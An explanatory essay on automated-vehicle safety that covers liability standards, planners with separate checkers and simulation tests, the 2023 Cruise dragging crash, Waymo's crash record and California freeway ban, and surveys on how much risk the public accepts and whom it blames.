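Mark Geistfeld, who writes on accident law, favours judging automated vehicles by their overall safety record. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so he treats the fleet as one very experienced driver. If testing before sale shows that the system is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, he argues, its design is reasonably safe, and the manufacturer should not be liable merely because the system failed to avoid a particular crash. Suppose a fleet kills 50 people where human drivers would have killed 100, and 10 of the 50 die because of mistakes that a careful person would not have made. The families of those 10 could not claim for a defective design under Geistfeld's rule, but they could claim from the manufacturer under the duty of care. The fleet could still operate under the duty of care. A taxi company with an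 excellent safety record has to pay when one of its drivers runs a red light, and few people think this punishes the company for being safe.

Other countries let victims recover compensation without proving that anyone was careless. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries that its operation causes, except in a few cases such as an act of God. In Britain, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims are compensated sooner this way, but the insurer and the manufacturer may still have to argue about whether the software drove badly, so they need a standard to judge it by.

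The duty of care also gives programmers little guidance, because a court decides what was reasonable only after a crash. RSS gives a figure in metres and Regulation 157 gives one in seconds. A manufacturer could cite either in its defence, but courts in England and the United States usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not proof.

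## How the rules are built into vehicles and how the vehicles have performed

A manufacturer that cites a safety rule in its defence has to show how it applied the rule. The rule may be a constraint inside the planner, or a separate checker may test the planner's chosen path against the rule and override it. Engineers may also use the rule as a test that simulated drives must pass before release, or as a claim in the safety case.

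A rule that a car must stay at least one metre from a parked van can be applied in four ways. As a constraint, it stops the planner from choosing a path that leaves only 0.8 metres. As a checker, it blocks that path after the planner has chosen it. As a test, it holds back software that produces such paths in simulation. In a safety case, the claim that the car leaves at least a metre needs evidence. Constraints and checkers act on every trip, while tests and safety cases only affect which software reaches the road.

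### Checking a planner that nobody can read

A learned planner is a neural network, so it has no line of code for the one-metre rule. Developers can't tell by inspecting the network what it will do beside an unusual vehicle, and retraining it to leave more room for vans may change how it drives in other situations.

A checker needs only the proposed path and the positions of nearby objects, so it can work without knowing the planner's reasons. Waymo argues that a single network running from camera pixels to steering commands can fail in ways that are hard to understand, and it considers its separate validation layer essential as "a hard backstop". It has been replacing its many specialised models, such as those for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, with a few large ones because it found the many models impossible to maintain. But having fewer models may leave engineers with fewer intermediate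 results to inspect, which would make the final check more important.

A car that rejects a path needs another one to follow. Mobileye's design has a primary system that proposes a decision, a "Guardian" that checks whether it is valid, and a fallback that supplies an alternative if the Guardian rejects it. The car follows a bad decision only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, independently of the others, any given pair is wrong together once in 100 million. There are three pairs, so the car follows a bad decision about three times in 100 million.

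Nvidia described another arrangement in January 2026, for driver-assistance software in a Mercedes-Benz. A learned network normally drives, while a conventional set of programs runs alongside it. An evaluator switches to the conventional programs when its confidence that the network can handle the situation safely is too low. Nvidia's Alpamayo network also produces a written explanation for the path it chooses, which helps engineers look for mistakes. The explanation is itself an output of the network, so a sensible one does not prove that the network chose the path for the reason given.

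All these designs are weaker if the planner and the checker rely on the same incorrect data about the scene. If the sensors miss a road worker, the planner may choose a path through where the worker is standing, and the checker may approve it. A checker can also be too strict. If it wrongly rejects one safe path in a thousand and the car plans ten times a second, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Braking suddenly each time would endanger the drivers behind.

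### Tests in simulation

A simulation can replay a recorded drive with new software in control of the car. In open-loop simulation, the simplest version, the surrounding traffic repeats what it did in the recording. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded driver behind does not react and may hit the car. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the car. Waymo considers closed-loop simulation essential for rare events, such as a driver cutting across three lanes of a freeway.

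Engineers could test a vehicle against the one-metre rule by simulating 10,000 passes of a parked van and recording the smallest gap in each. If no pass breaks the rule, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That figure applies only to the kinds of van, street and traffic in the simulation.

Waymo uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to search its road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles for poor driving, including danger, broken traffic laws, uncomfortable braking and jerky turns. Waymo keeps the Critic separate so that the driving software does not evaluate its own performance.

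For collision tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. This model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver and resembles the model drivers in UN Regulation 157. In 2022 Waymo published results for reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the crashes, and the model driver avoided 62.5%.

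### Safety cases and ethics assurance cases

According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, the company decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it, using set approval guidelines rather than crash statistics. Its safety case explains the methods, gives the results, and provides for an independent review of whether the process is appropriate. After release, crash data show whether the process worked.

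A safety case can show that total risk is low without showing who bears it. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose an ethics assurance case to fill this gap. Developers state an ethical principle, justify it, translate it into design requirements and show that the vehicle meets them. Menon and Alexander do not recommend any principle, although they assume that the vehicle complies with human rights law.

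A company that adopts the principle of not protecting its passengers by endangering cyclists could require that no software update raise the risk to cyclists in order to lower the risk to passengers. It could test this in thousands of simulated encounters. In the earlier example of a fleet driving between trucks and cyclists, an update that moved the cars 10 centimetres closer to the cyclists would fail the test. The same update might pass an ordinary safety case because total injuries would rise only from 160 to 165.

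Menon and Alexander distinguish the ethics embedded in a vehicle's behaviour (implemented ethics) from the professional conduct of its developers (engineering ethics). Honest, careful engineers can still build a car that shifts risk onto pedestrians. Formally proving that the car meets its specification does not prevent this, because the specification may leave out a danger, or the surroundings may change after engineers wrote it.

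Consent is harder to build into a design. If automated vehicles move risk from passengers to pedestrians, the pedestrians have not agreed to the added risk. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody asked pedestrians to accept the risk from human drivers either. Their method lets a reviewer see a company's choice, but a company can still write a well-organised case for a bad principle.

These documents could also matter in court. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for its standard of care, then trace responsibility to the people who designed and deployed it. Under this approach, a company that left out a checker or ignored its warnings would have to explain why.

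### The minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation. "Minimal" means as low as the circumstances allow, so a car with a failing sensor might pull onto the shoulder, while one with a serious steering fault might stop in its lane. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach this condition without a human driver.

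A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a sensible rule for reaching this state can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

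The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and had not kept track of the pedestrian. After a side impact, the software was supposed to move the car out of traffic. That is reasonable after a minor scrape, but in this case moving the car made the collision worse.

Better detection of people under the car would help, and so would a rule that allows for failed detection. The car had just hit something, and the software had lost track of a person who had been in front of it. Planning software designed for blocked views treats a hidden space as if it might contain a road user, and the space under a car is also hidden. A cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision until a person had checked around and under it. This would sometimes block a lane for several minutes after a minor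 scrape, which is much less serious than dragging someone.

Safe-distance rules do not cover this situation, because they are designed to prevent a first collision. The careful-driver standard covers it more easily. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay still in similar cases. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a rate so low that ordinary test driving might never have revealed the flaw.

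California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. In Menon and Alexander's terms, the dragging was a failure of implemented ethics, and the false report was a failure of engineering ethics. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

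### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo has published much more evidence about its performance than other operators have. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

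Waymo calculates these figures by dividing its crashes by its miles and comparing the result with a rate for human drivers. Its crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human rate comes from police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

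Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes rather than the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate. The human rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by 74%.

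The reduction varies widely by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. A car has much less control over being hit by other vehicles than over hitting them.

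The size of the reduction also depends on how often human drivers have injury crashes in each city. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. The human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reductions are 71% and 90%.

### What the figures leave out

The human crash rate is an average for all drivers, so the comparison does not show whether Waymo's cars drive better than careful and competent people. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The cities it covers have little snow.

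Police data exclude vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact. This keeps its figures comparable with police data, but they omit injuries such as those of a cyclist who swerves to avoid a Waymo car and falls.

Empty cars also make injuries less likely. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all American operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passengers. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Jang attributed to this difference in occupancy about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often crashes cause an injury. Some of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes may therefore come from empty seats rather than better driving. But empty seats cannot explain why Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes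 in which an airbag opens in any vehicle, or why it injures far fewer pedestrians.

The software has changed repeatedly over those 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, warns that firm conclusions are difficult because the current system may differ from the one that drove many of the miles. A steady record across many versions is some evidence that Waymo's release process works, but the next update could still contain a serious fault.

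### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not give a separate rate for deaths. The published rates imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the finding that Waymo has fewer of these crashes does not depend much on chance, because even eight would have been a reduction of 86%.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Koopman and Widen use an American average of about one death per 74 million miles, which would mean 3.7 deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then hit him. A fleet with the average death rate would have two or fewer deaths in 271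 million miles about 29% of the time, so a count of two would not show that Waymo prevents deaths.

The national average is also a poor comparison for city streets because it includes freeways and rural roads. Serious crashes have fallen so much that deaths have probably fallen too, especially since another road user ran into the Waymo in both fatal crashes. The record does not yet show how much deaths have fallen.

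### Insurers and other operators

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that operators must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that people would normally report to the police, which were 22% of the 736 reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

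The results varied by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to Collision Repair Mag. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. The San Francisco figure is far below the 90% Waymo reports, partly because IIHS also counted crashes that injured nobody. Waymo's cars seem to avoid severe crashes in San Francisco much better than minor ones.

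*Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which is what a rule about safe following distances should achieve. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, they would probably have been hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

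Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, which answers part of Koopman and Widen's concern that automated fleets get credit for having newer vehicles.

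Other operators are much harder to judge. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, but neither had published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Jang compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated vehicles ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

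Without Waymo, the figure was 14 for every 100, but the data were so sparse that the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 45. Jang's method also cannot show whether any operator crashes less often than people do, because a company that doubled its crashes of every kind would still have the same mix.

The federal data are also easy to misread. Waymo records "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects only reports marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because a company may tow a lightly damaged car that cannot resume driving on its own.

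### School buses, closed lanes and police cars

Injury statistics leave out incidents in which a driverless car breaks an important rule but hurts no one. The cars in Waymo's school-bus recall stopped for the bus but set off too soon. The law is precise, and a programmer could write it as a hard constraint that keeps the car stopped until the bus's signals are off. The later violation in Austin happened after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

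These cars may have kept a safe distance from everyone their sensors could detect. But the law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks clear, because a child they cannot see may run out from behind the bus.

Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo cars drove into active construction zones in May 2026 and that the company then accepted restrictions and made corrections. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem. It paused its freeway rides and gradually resumed them from late July, but on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California.

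A ban on entering closed lanes is easy to state but hard to apply, because the car must recognise a closure from cones, signs and parked trucks, which crews arrange differently at each site. A car that misses the closure breaks a traffic rule and may also breach the duty of care owed to the people working there. The repeat in November shows that the earlier corrections were not enough, although Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly.

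Another incident that month involved a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass California Highway Patrol officers during a break on Highway 280. A car may normally pass slower vehicles if there is room, but the exception for police directions should have overridden that default, as in defeasible logic. The car appears to have followed the default anyway.

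On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. The company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The two recalls over closed lanes and manual traffic control followed later that month.

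Waymo points out that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the department based its decision on what the cars did and the danger to construction workers. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so its good record on city streets does not contradict that decision. The restriction will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

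## What people accept from vehicles that can cause harm

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over incidents that injured nobody. The public can also reject automated vehicles without a crash, by refusing to ride in them, buy them or share a street with them. But few people seem to expect a vehicle that never causes harm. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, describe eight discussion groups with 65 people in the Bristol area of England, where one participant said of road safety, "It's not absolute safety because then we wouldn't even travel". It is less clear how much risk people will accept from a machine, and whether they will accept it for themselves or only for others.

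### How much safer than human drivers

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, about half of them on ordinary cars and the rest on self-driving ones. Each person rated a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". More people accepted the lower rates. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones.

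Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5, compared with 4.7 in China. People asked for a lower ratio when the harm was smaller, with 3.5 in both countries for crashes that only damaged property.

The table shows the death rates that half of each group accepted, and the actual rates at about that time.

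| Road deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual | 85 | 188 |

Human driving is also unacceptable by these answers. Actual deaths were eight times what half the Korean respondents would accept from ordinary cars, and about 90 times what half the Chinese respondents would. People live with that risk because they need to travel, so the answers are a poor guide to what they will tolerate in practice. The ratio between the risks they accept from the two kinds of car is probably more reliable, since both groups may have understated their tolerance in the same way.

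Mobileye's researchers assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, far more than the survey's figure of four to five times. But half the Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about 376 times safer than actual traffic, which is much closer to Mobileye's figure. A company could therefore cite the same survey to support either a lenient target or a very strict one.

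### Drivers who rate themselves highly

People may make these demands because they compare the car with themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half of them considered a self-driving car and half a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent estimated that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they drove more safely than a given standard were much less willing to accept a car that only met it.

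In a second survey, 896 Americans ranked themselves among the country's drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile, although only half of drivers can be above the 50th. The wording was confusing, however, because the question explained safety as a lower chance of dying, but people answered by saying how many drivers the car should outperform.

Some people may be right to refuse a car that is slightly safer than average. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, point out that a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes. Suppose that over some period 90 drivers have one crash each and 10 drivers have 11 each. The average is two crashes per driver. A car that is 10% safer than average would have 1.8, which is worse than 90 of the 100 drivers.

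Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting people's overconfidence would change what they demanded. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. Those participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change. So although overconfidence predicts high demands on self-driving cars, it may not cause them.

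Lack of trust is another explanation. Liu and colleagues asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a ride with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the car. Their lower trust in its driving, rather than their greater fear of it, accounted for the difference. They may not have believed the car was as safe as the researchers told them.

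High safety demands could lead to more deaths if they delay the use of automated cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That benefit depends on people using them. However, all these surveys asked about imagined rides, and Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in.

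### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

People may also object to how a car divides the remaining danger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about a car that must kill either its passenger or people on the road. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

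In the third survey, participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save more people, but they were less willing to buy such a car. The 259 participants imagined themselves in the car, some alone and others with another person, such as a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and a relative to save more people. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone gains if other people's cars minimise deaths, but each person prefers a car that protects its own passengers.

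Respondents also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimise deaths. In a survey of 376 people, average support for such a law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law might cause more deaths by delaying safer cars than it would prevent in these dilemmas.

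That warning depends on how much weight buyers would give to an event they will almost certainly never experience. The surveys described deaths as certain, and asked people to imagine their own deaths just before asking what they would buy. Taxi passengers do not choose the software, and the European Union already forbids automated vehicles from prioritising the protection of their occupants over that of people outside. The surveys also do not cover the more common version of the conflict, in which a car drives a few centimetres closer to cyclists to protect its passengers from lorries.

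### Who gets the blame

People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a person who does the same thing. In five of the six crash scenarios in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human-driven ones and trusted them less.

Trial judges also judge driverless vehicles more harshly than human drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 judges, nearly all of them American. In one experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either a human driver's vision or a driverless taxi's sensors. The judges assigned more of the fault to the taxi when it was driverless, even though they had read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.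 This difference can decide a case because, in the courts concerned, a pedestrian who is more than half at fault receives nothing.

The other 436 judges only had to set the damages, since the taxi company was already liable. They awarded more when the taxi was driverless, although the injury was the same. The first result may be defensible, because a company can test its sensors against glare before putting a car on the road, but it is hard to think of a defence for the second. Widen and Koopman want the law to hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human, but these experiments suggest that judges might apply that duty more strictly to the computer.

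People may blame an automated vehicle even when someone else caused the crash. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, people notice that the person inside had no control, imagine that a human driver would have avoided the crash, and conclude that the company is liable. People who distrust the technology are more likely to reason this way.

It is sometimes reasonable to count a crash against an automated vehicle even when another driver is blamed, for example when the vehicle brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* argues, among other points, that ignoring such crashes gives companies less reason to avoid collisions that others start.

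The pattern changes when a person and a machine share the driving. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked 786 people about imaginary cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. If only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes and a pedestrian died, they blamed the human more. Participants rated a machine in the main role at 57 out of 100 for blame and responsibility when a human was monitoring it, and 68 when another machine was.

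Other research on shared driving has produced conflicting findings about blame. Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, reports that people assign most of the blame to the driver, even for crashes the researchers thought the driver could not reasonably have avoided. The Society for Risk Analysis reports the opposite in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, but it may have a remote assistant, like the one who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. It is not known whether people would shift blame from the company to that assistant.

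### Patience, irritation and bending the rules

Cyclists in the Bristol groups hoped automated vehicles would give them the room the Highway Code recommends and would never lose patience. Some women cyclists wanted all lorries and white vans to become driverless. One man suggested that a car could pass closer if it slowed down, so a fixed one-metre rule may not match what cyclists want. Another participant doubted that software would detect that a cyclist was nervous and leave more space.

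These views come from a small group who were better educated than the British public and who spoke soon after two fatal crashes in March 2018, one involving a Tesla and one an Uber test car. They still show that people judge a vehicle by ordinary encounters as well as by crashes. One participant worried that a car programmed above all to be safe "might just shut down" among inconsiderate road users, much as robots have frozen in crowds.

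Cautious driving can annoy people. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a survey in which slow driving and similar behaviour made people angrier when the driver was a machine than when it was a human. Sparrow and Howard expect human drivers to exploit cautious cars by cutting in front of them, and pedestrians to step out because they know the cars will stop. They see no easy way to discourage the pedestrians, since a society could hardly decide that anyone who crosses in the wrong place should expect to be hit.

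A car that bends the rules to keep traffic moving faces a different kind of disapproval. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had British participants read nine short stories in which a vehicle straddled the line in the middle of the road, for example to avoid a pedestrian, go round a large puddle or pass a cyclist. A group of 129 people read versions with a broken line, which the vehicle could legally cross if the driver judged it safe. Another 152 people read versions with a solid double line, which made crossing illegal.

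Participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted them less. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. Reading the stories could raise or lower participants' general acceptance of automated vehicles, depending on how events turned out.

These results complicate Gerdes and Thornton's proposal to let a planner weigh most traffic laws against delay. A car that waits behind a parked van irritates the drivers behind it, but one that crosses a solid line and hits something will probably be blamed more than a human driver would. Ricci and colleagues report that responses were also mixed when the British Law Commissions asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians.

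### More assertive cars and local disputes

In 2025 Waymo nevertheless moved towards more assertive driving, saying it had made its cars more confident in San Francisco traffic, where hesitant ones had been getting in the way. That September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. In November 2026 another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The new driving style may not have caused either incident, but people forgive such conduct less readily in a machine than in a human driver.

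American opinion of self-driving cars has changed slowly. In American Automobile Association polls cited by Shariff and colleagues, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the association's 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers were still afraid.

People seem more accepting of driverless cars in some places where the cars are common. A 2025 poll by GrowSF, a local political group, found that about two thirds of San Francisco voters supported driverless taxis, compared with fewer than half in 2023. In Boston, which had no such service, city councillors proposed that summer to require a human safety operator in every automated vehicle. Familiarity may not fully explain this contrast, because Boston's dispute was partly about drivers' jobs and a poll of voters is not comparable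 with a proposal by councillors.

Conflicts over driverless cars have continued even as people have become familiar with them, including two in 2025 that were not about crash rates. In June, protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire during demonstrations about immigration raids. In October, a Waymo car killed a popular shop cat in San Francisco, and a city supervisor then called for voters in each county to decide whether driverless cars could operate there.

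### Whether explicit rules raise trust

None of the experiments described here directly tested whether people trust a car more if they know what it must do, as supporters of formal rules often assume. The Bristol participants wanted standard national rules, and one did not trust car companies to decide whom a car should protect, but this does not show that they would trust a car because it had rules. Zhang and colleagues recommend formal protocols and more transparent decisions, although their experiments measured reactions to manoeuvres. The comparison of rulebooks with crowd judgements tested whether the two favoured the same drives, not whether people trusted the car.

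The closest evidence suggests that an explicit rule can deter buyers. In the last survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, people were much less willing to buy a car when they knew that the law would require it to minimise deaths. They objected to what the rule required, so a promise to leave cyclists more room might make people more willing to buy one.

A promise of safety can also make a failure feel worse. Shariff and colleagues describe research on "betrayal aversion", the strong reaction people have when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment, participants could choose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working or one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They chose the first, although its overall risk was about twice as high. If a company advertises that its car will never cause a crash, the first crash it causes may damage trust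 more than if the company had promised less.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups the same safety record, show only one group the car's rules, and measure trust before and after both groups read about a crash.

### Accepting a rule and justifying it

A popular rule can still be unjust. People in cars might well support the fleet in Goodall's example, which saves many of them but causes additional pedestrian deaths, because the added danger falls on someone else. A survey of passengers would miss the objection that this is unfair to pedestrians. Acceptance can also rest on a mistake, such as a driver's belief that two thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the same way.

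A justified rule can also be unpopular. If RAND's estimate is right, the case for allowing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver is strong, although few Americans say they would ride in one. Public opinion still matters, because these cars save lives only if people use them. People exposed to a risk also have a claim to be heard about it. But Hansson's test for acceptable risk depends on whether the system is fair and benefits the people it endangers, which a poll cannot establish.

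### Whether people should still be allowed to drive

Sparrow and Howard argue that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers. They also argue that driving by hand should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to other people, because a human driver will then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

Sparrow and Howard's argument starts from the idea that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk other people's. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because people need transport, and bans drunk driving because the extra danger is unnecessary. If a car can drive itself more safely than a person can, a person who takes the wheel also adds unnecessary danger. They expect the change to begin in court, when an injured pedestrian sues a driver for not letting the software drive.

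They consider the objection that the public has not demanded speed limiters, even though these would also save many lives. They reply that a limiter restricts drivers, while automated driving frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses to use automated driving. That may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't resolve the moral comparison. If unnecessary danger is enough to make driving by hand wrong, driving without a limiter seems wrong already.

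Another objection is that a car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard accept that someone who puts duties to individuals first might want to wait until the car beats even the best driver. They reply that engineers will close the gap quickly, and that governments should meanwhile choose the policy that saves more lives.

In the earlier example of 100 drivers, replacing all of them with cars that had 1.8 crashes each would reduce total crashes from 200 to 180. But the 90 careful drivers had only one crash each, so they added no danger by driving themselves instead of using the cars, and the comparison with drunk driving does not fit them. If the cars had 82% fewer crashes than average, the reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes, each would have 0.36 crashes and be safer than every driver in the example.

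Sparrow and Howard's argument is already strong for city streets where cars perform that well, but Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. Sparrow and Howard doubt that governments could ban all manual driving at once, because owners keep a car for about ten years and some are attached to driving. They think a law is more likely to cover new cars, or to ban manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. A narrower law also fits their moral argument better, because someone in a snowy town with an old car may have no safer way to get to work, whereas a drunk driver could have called a taxi.
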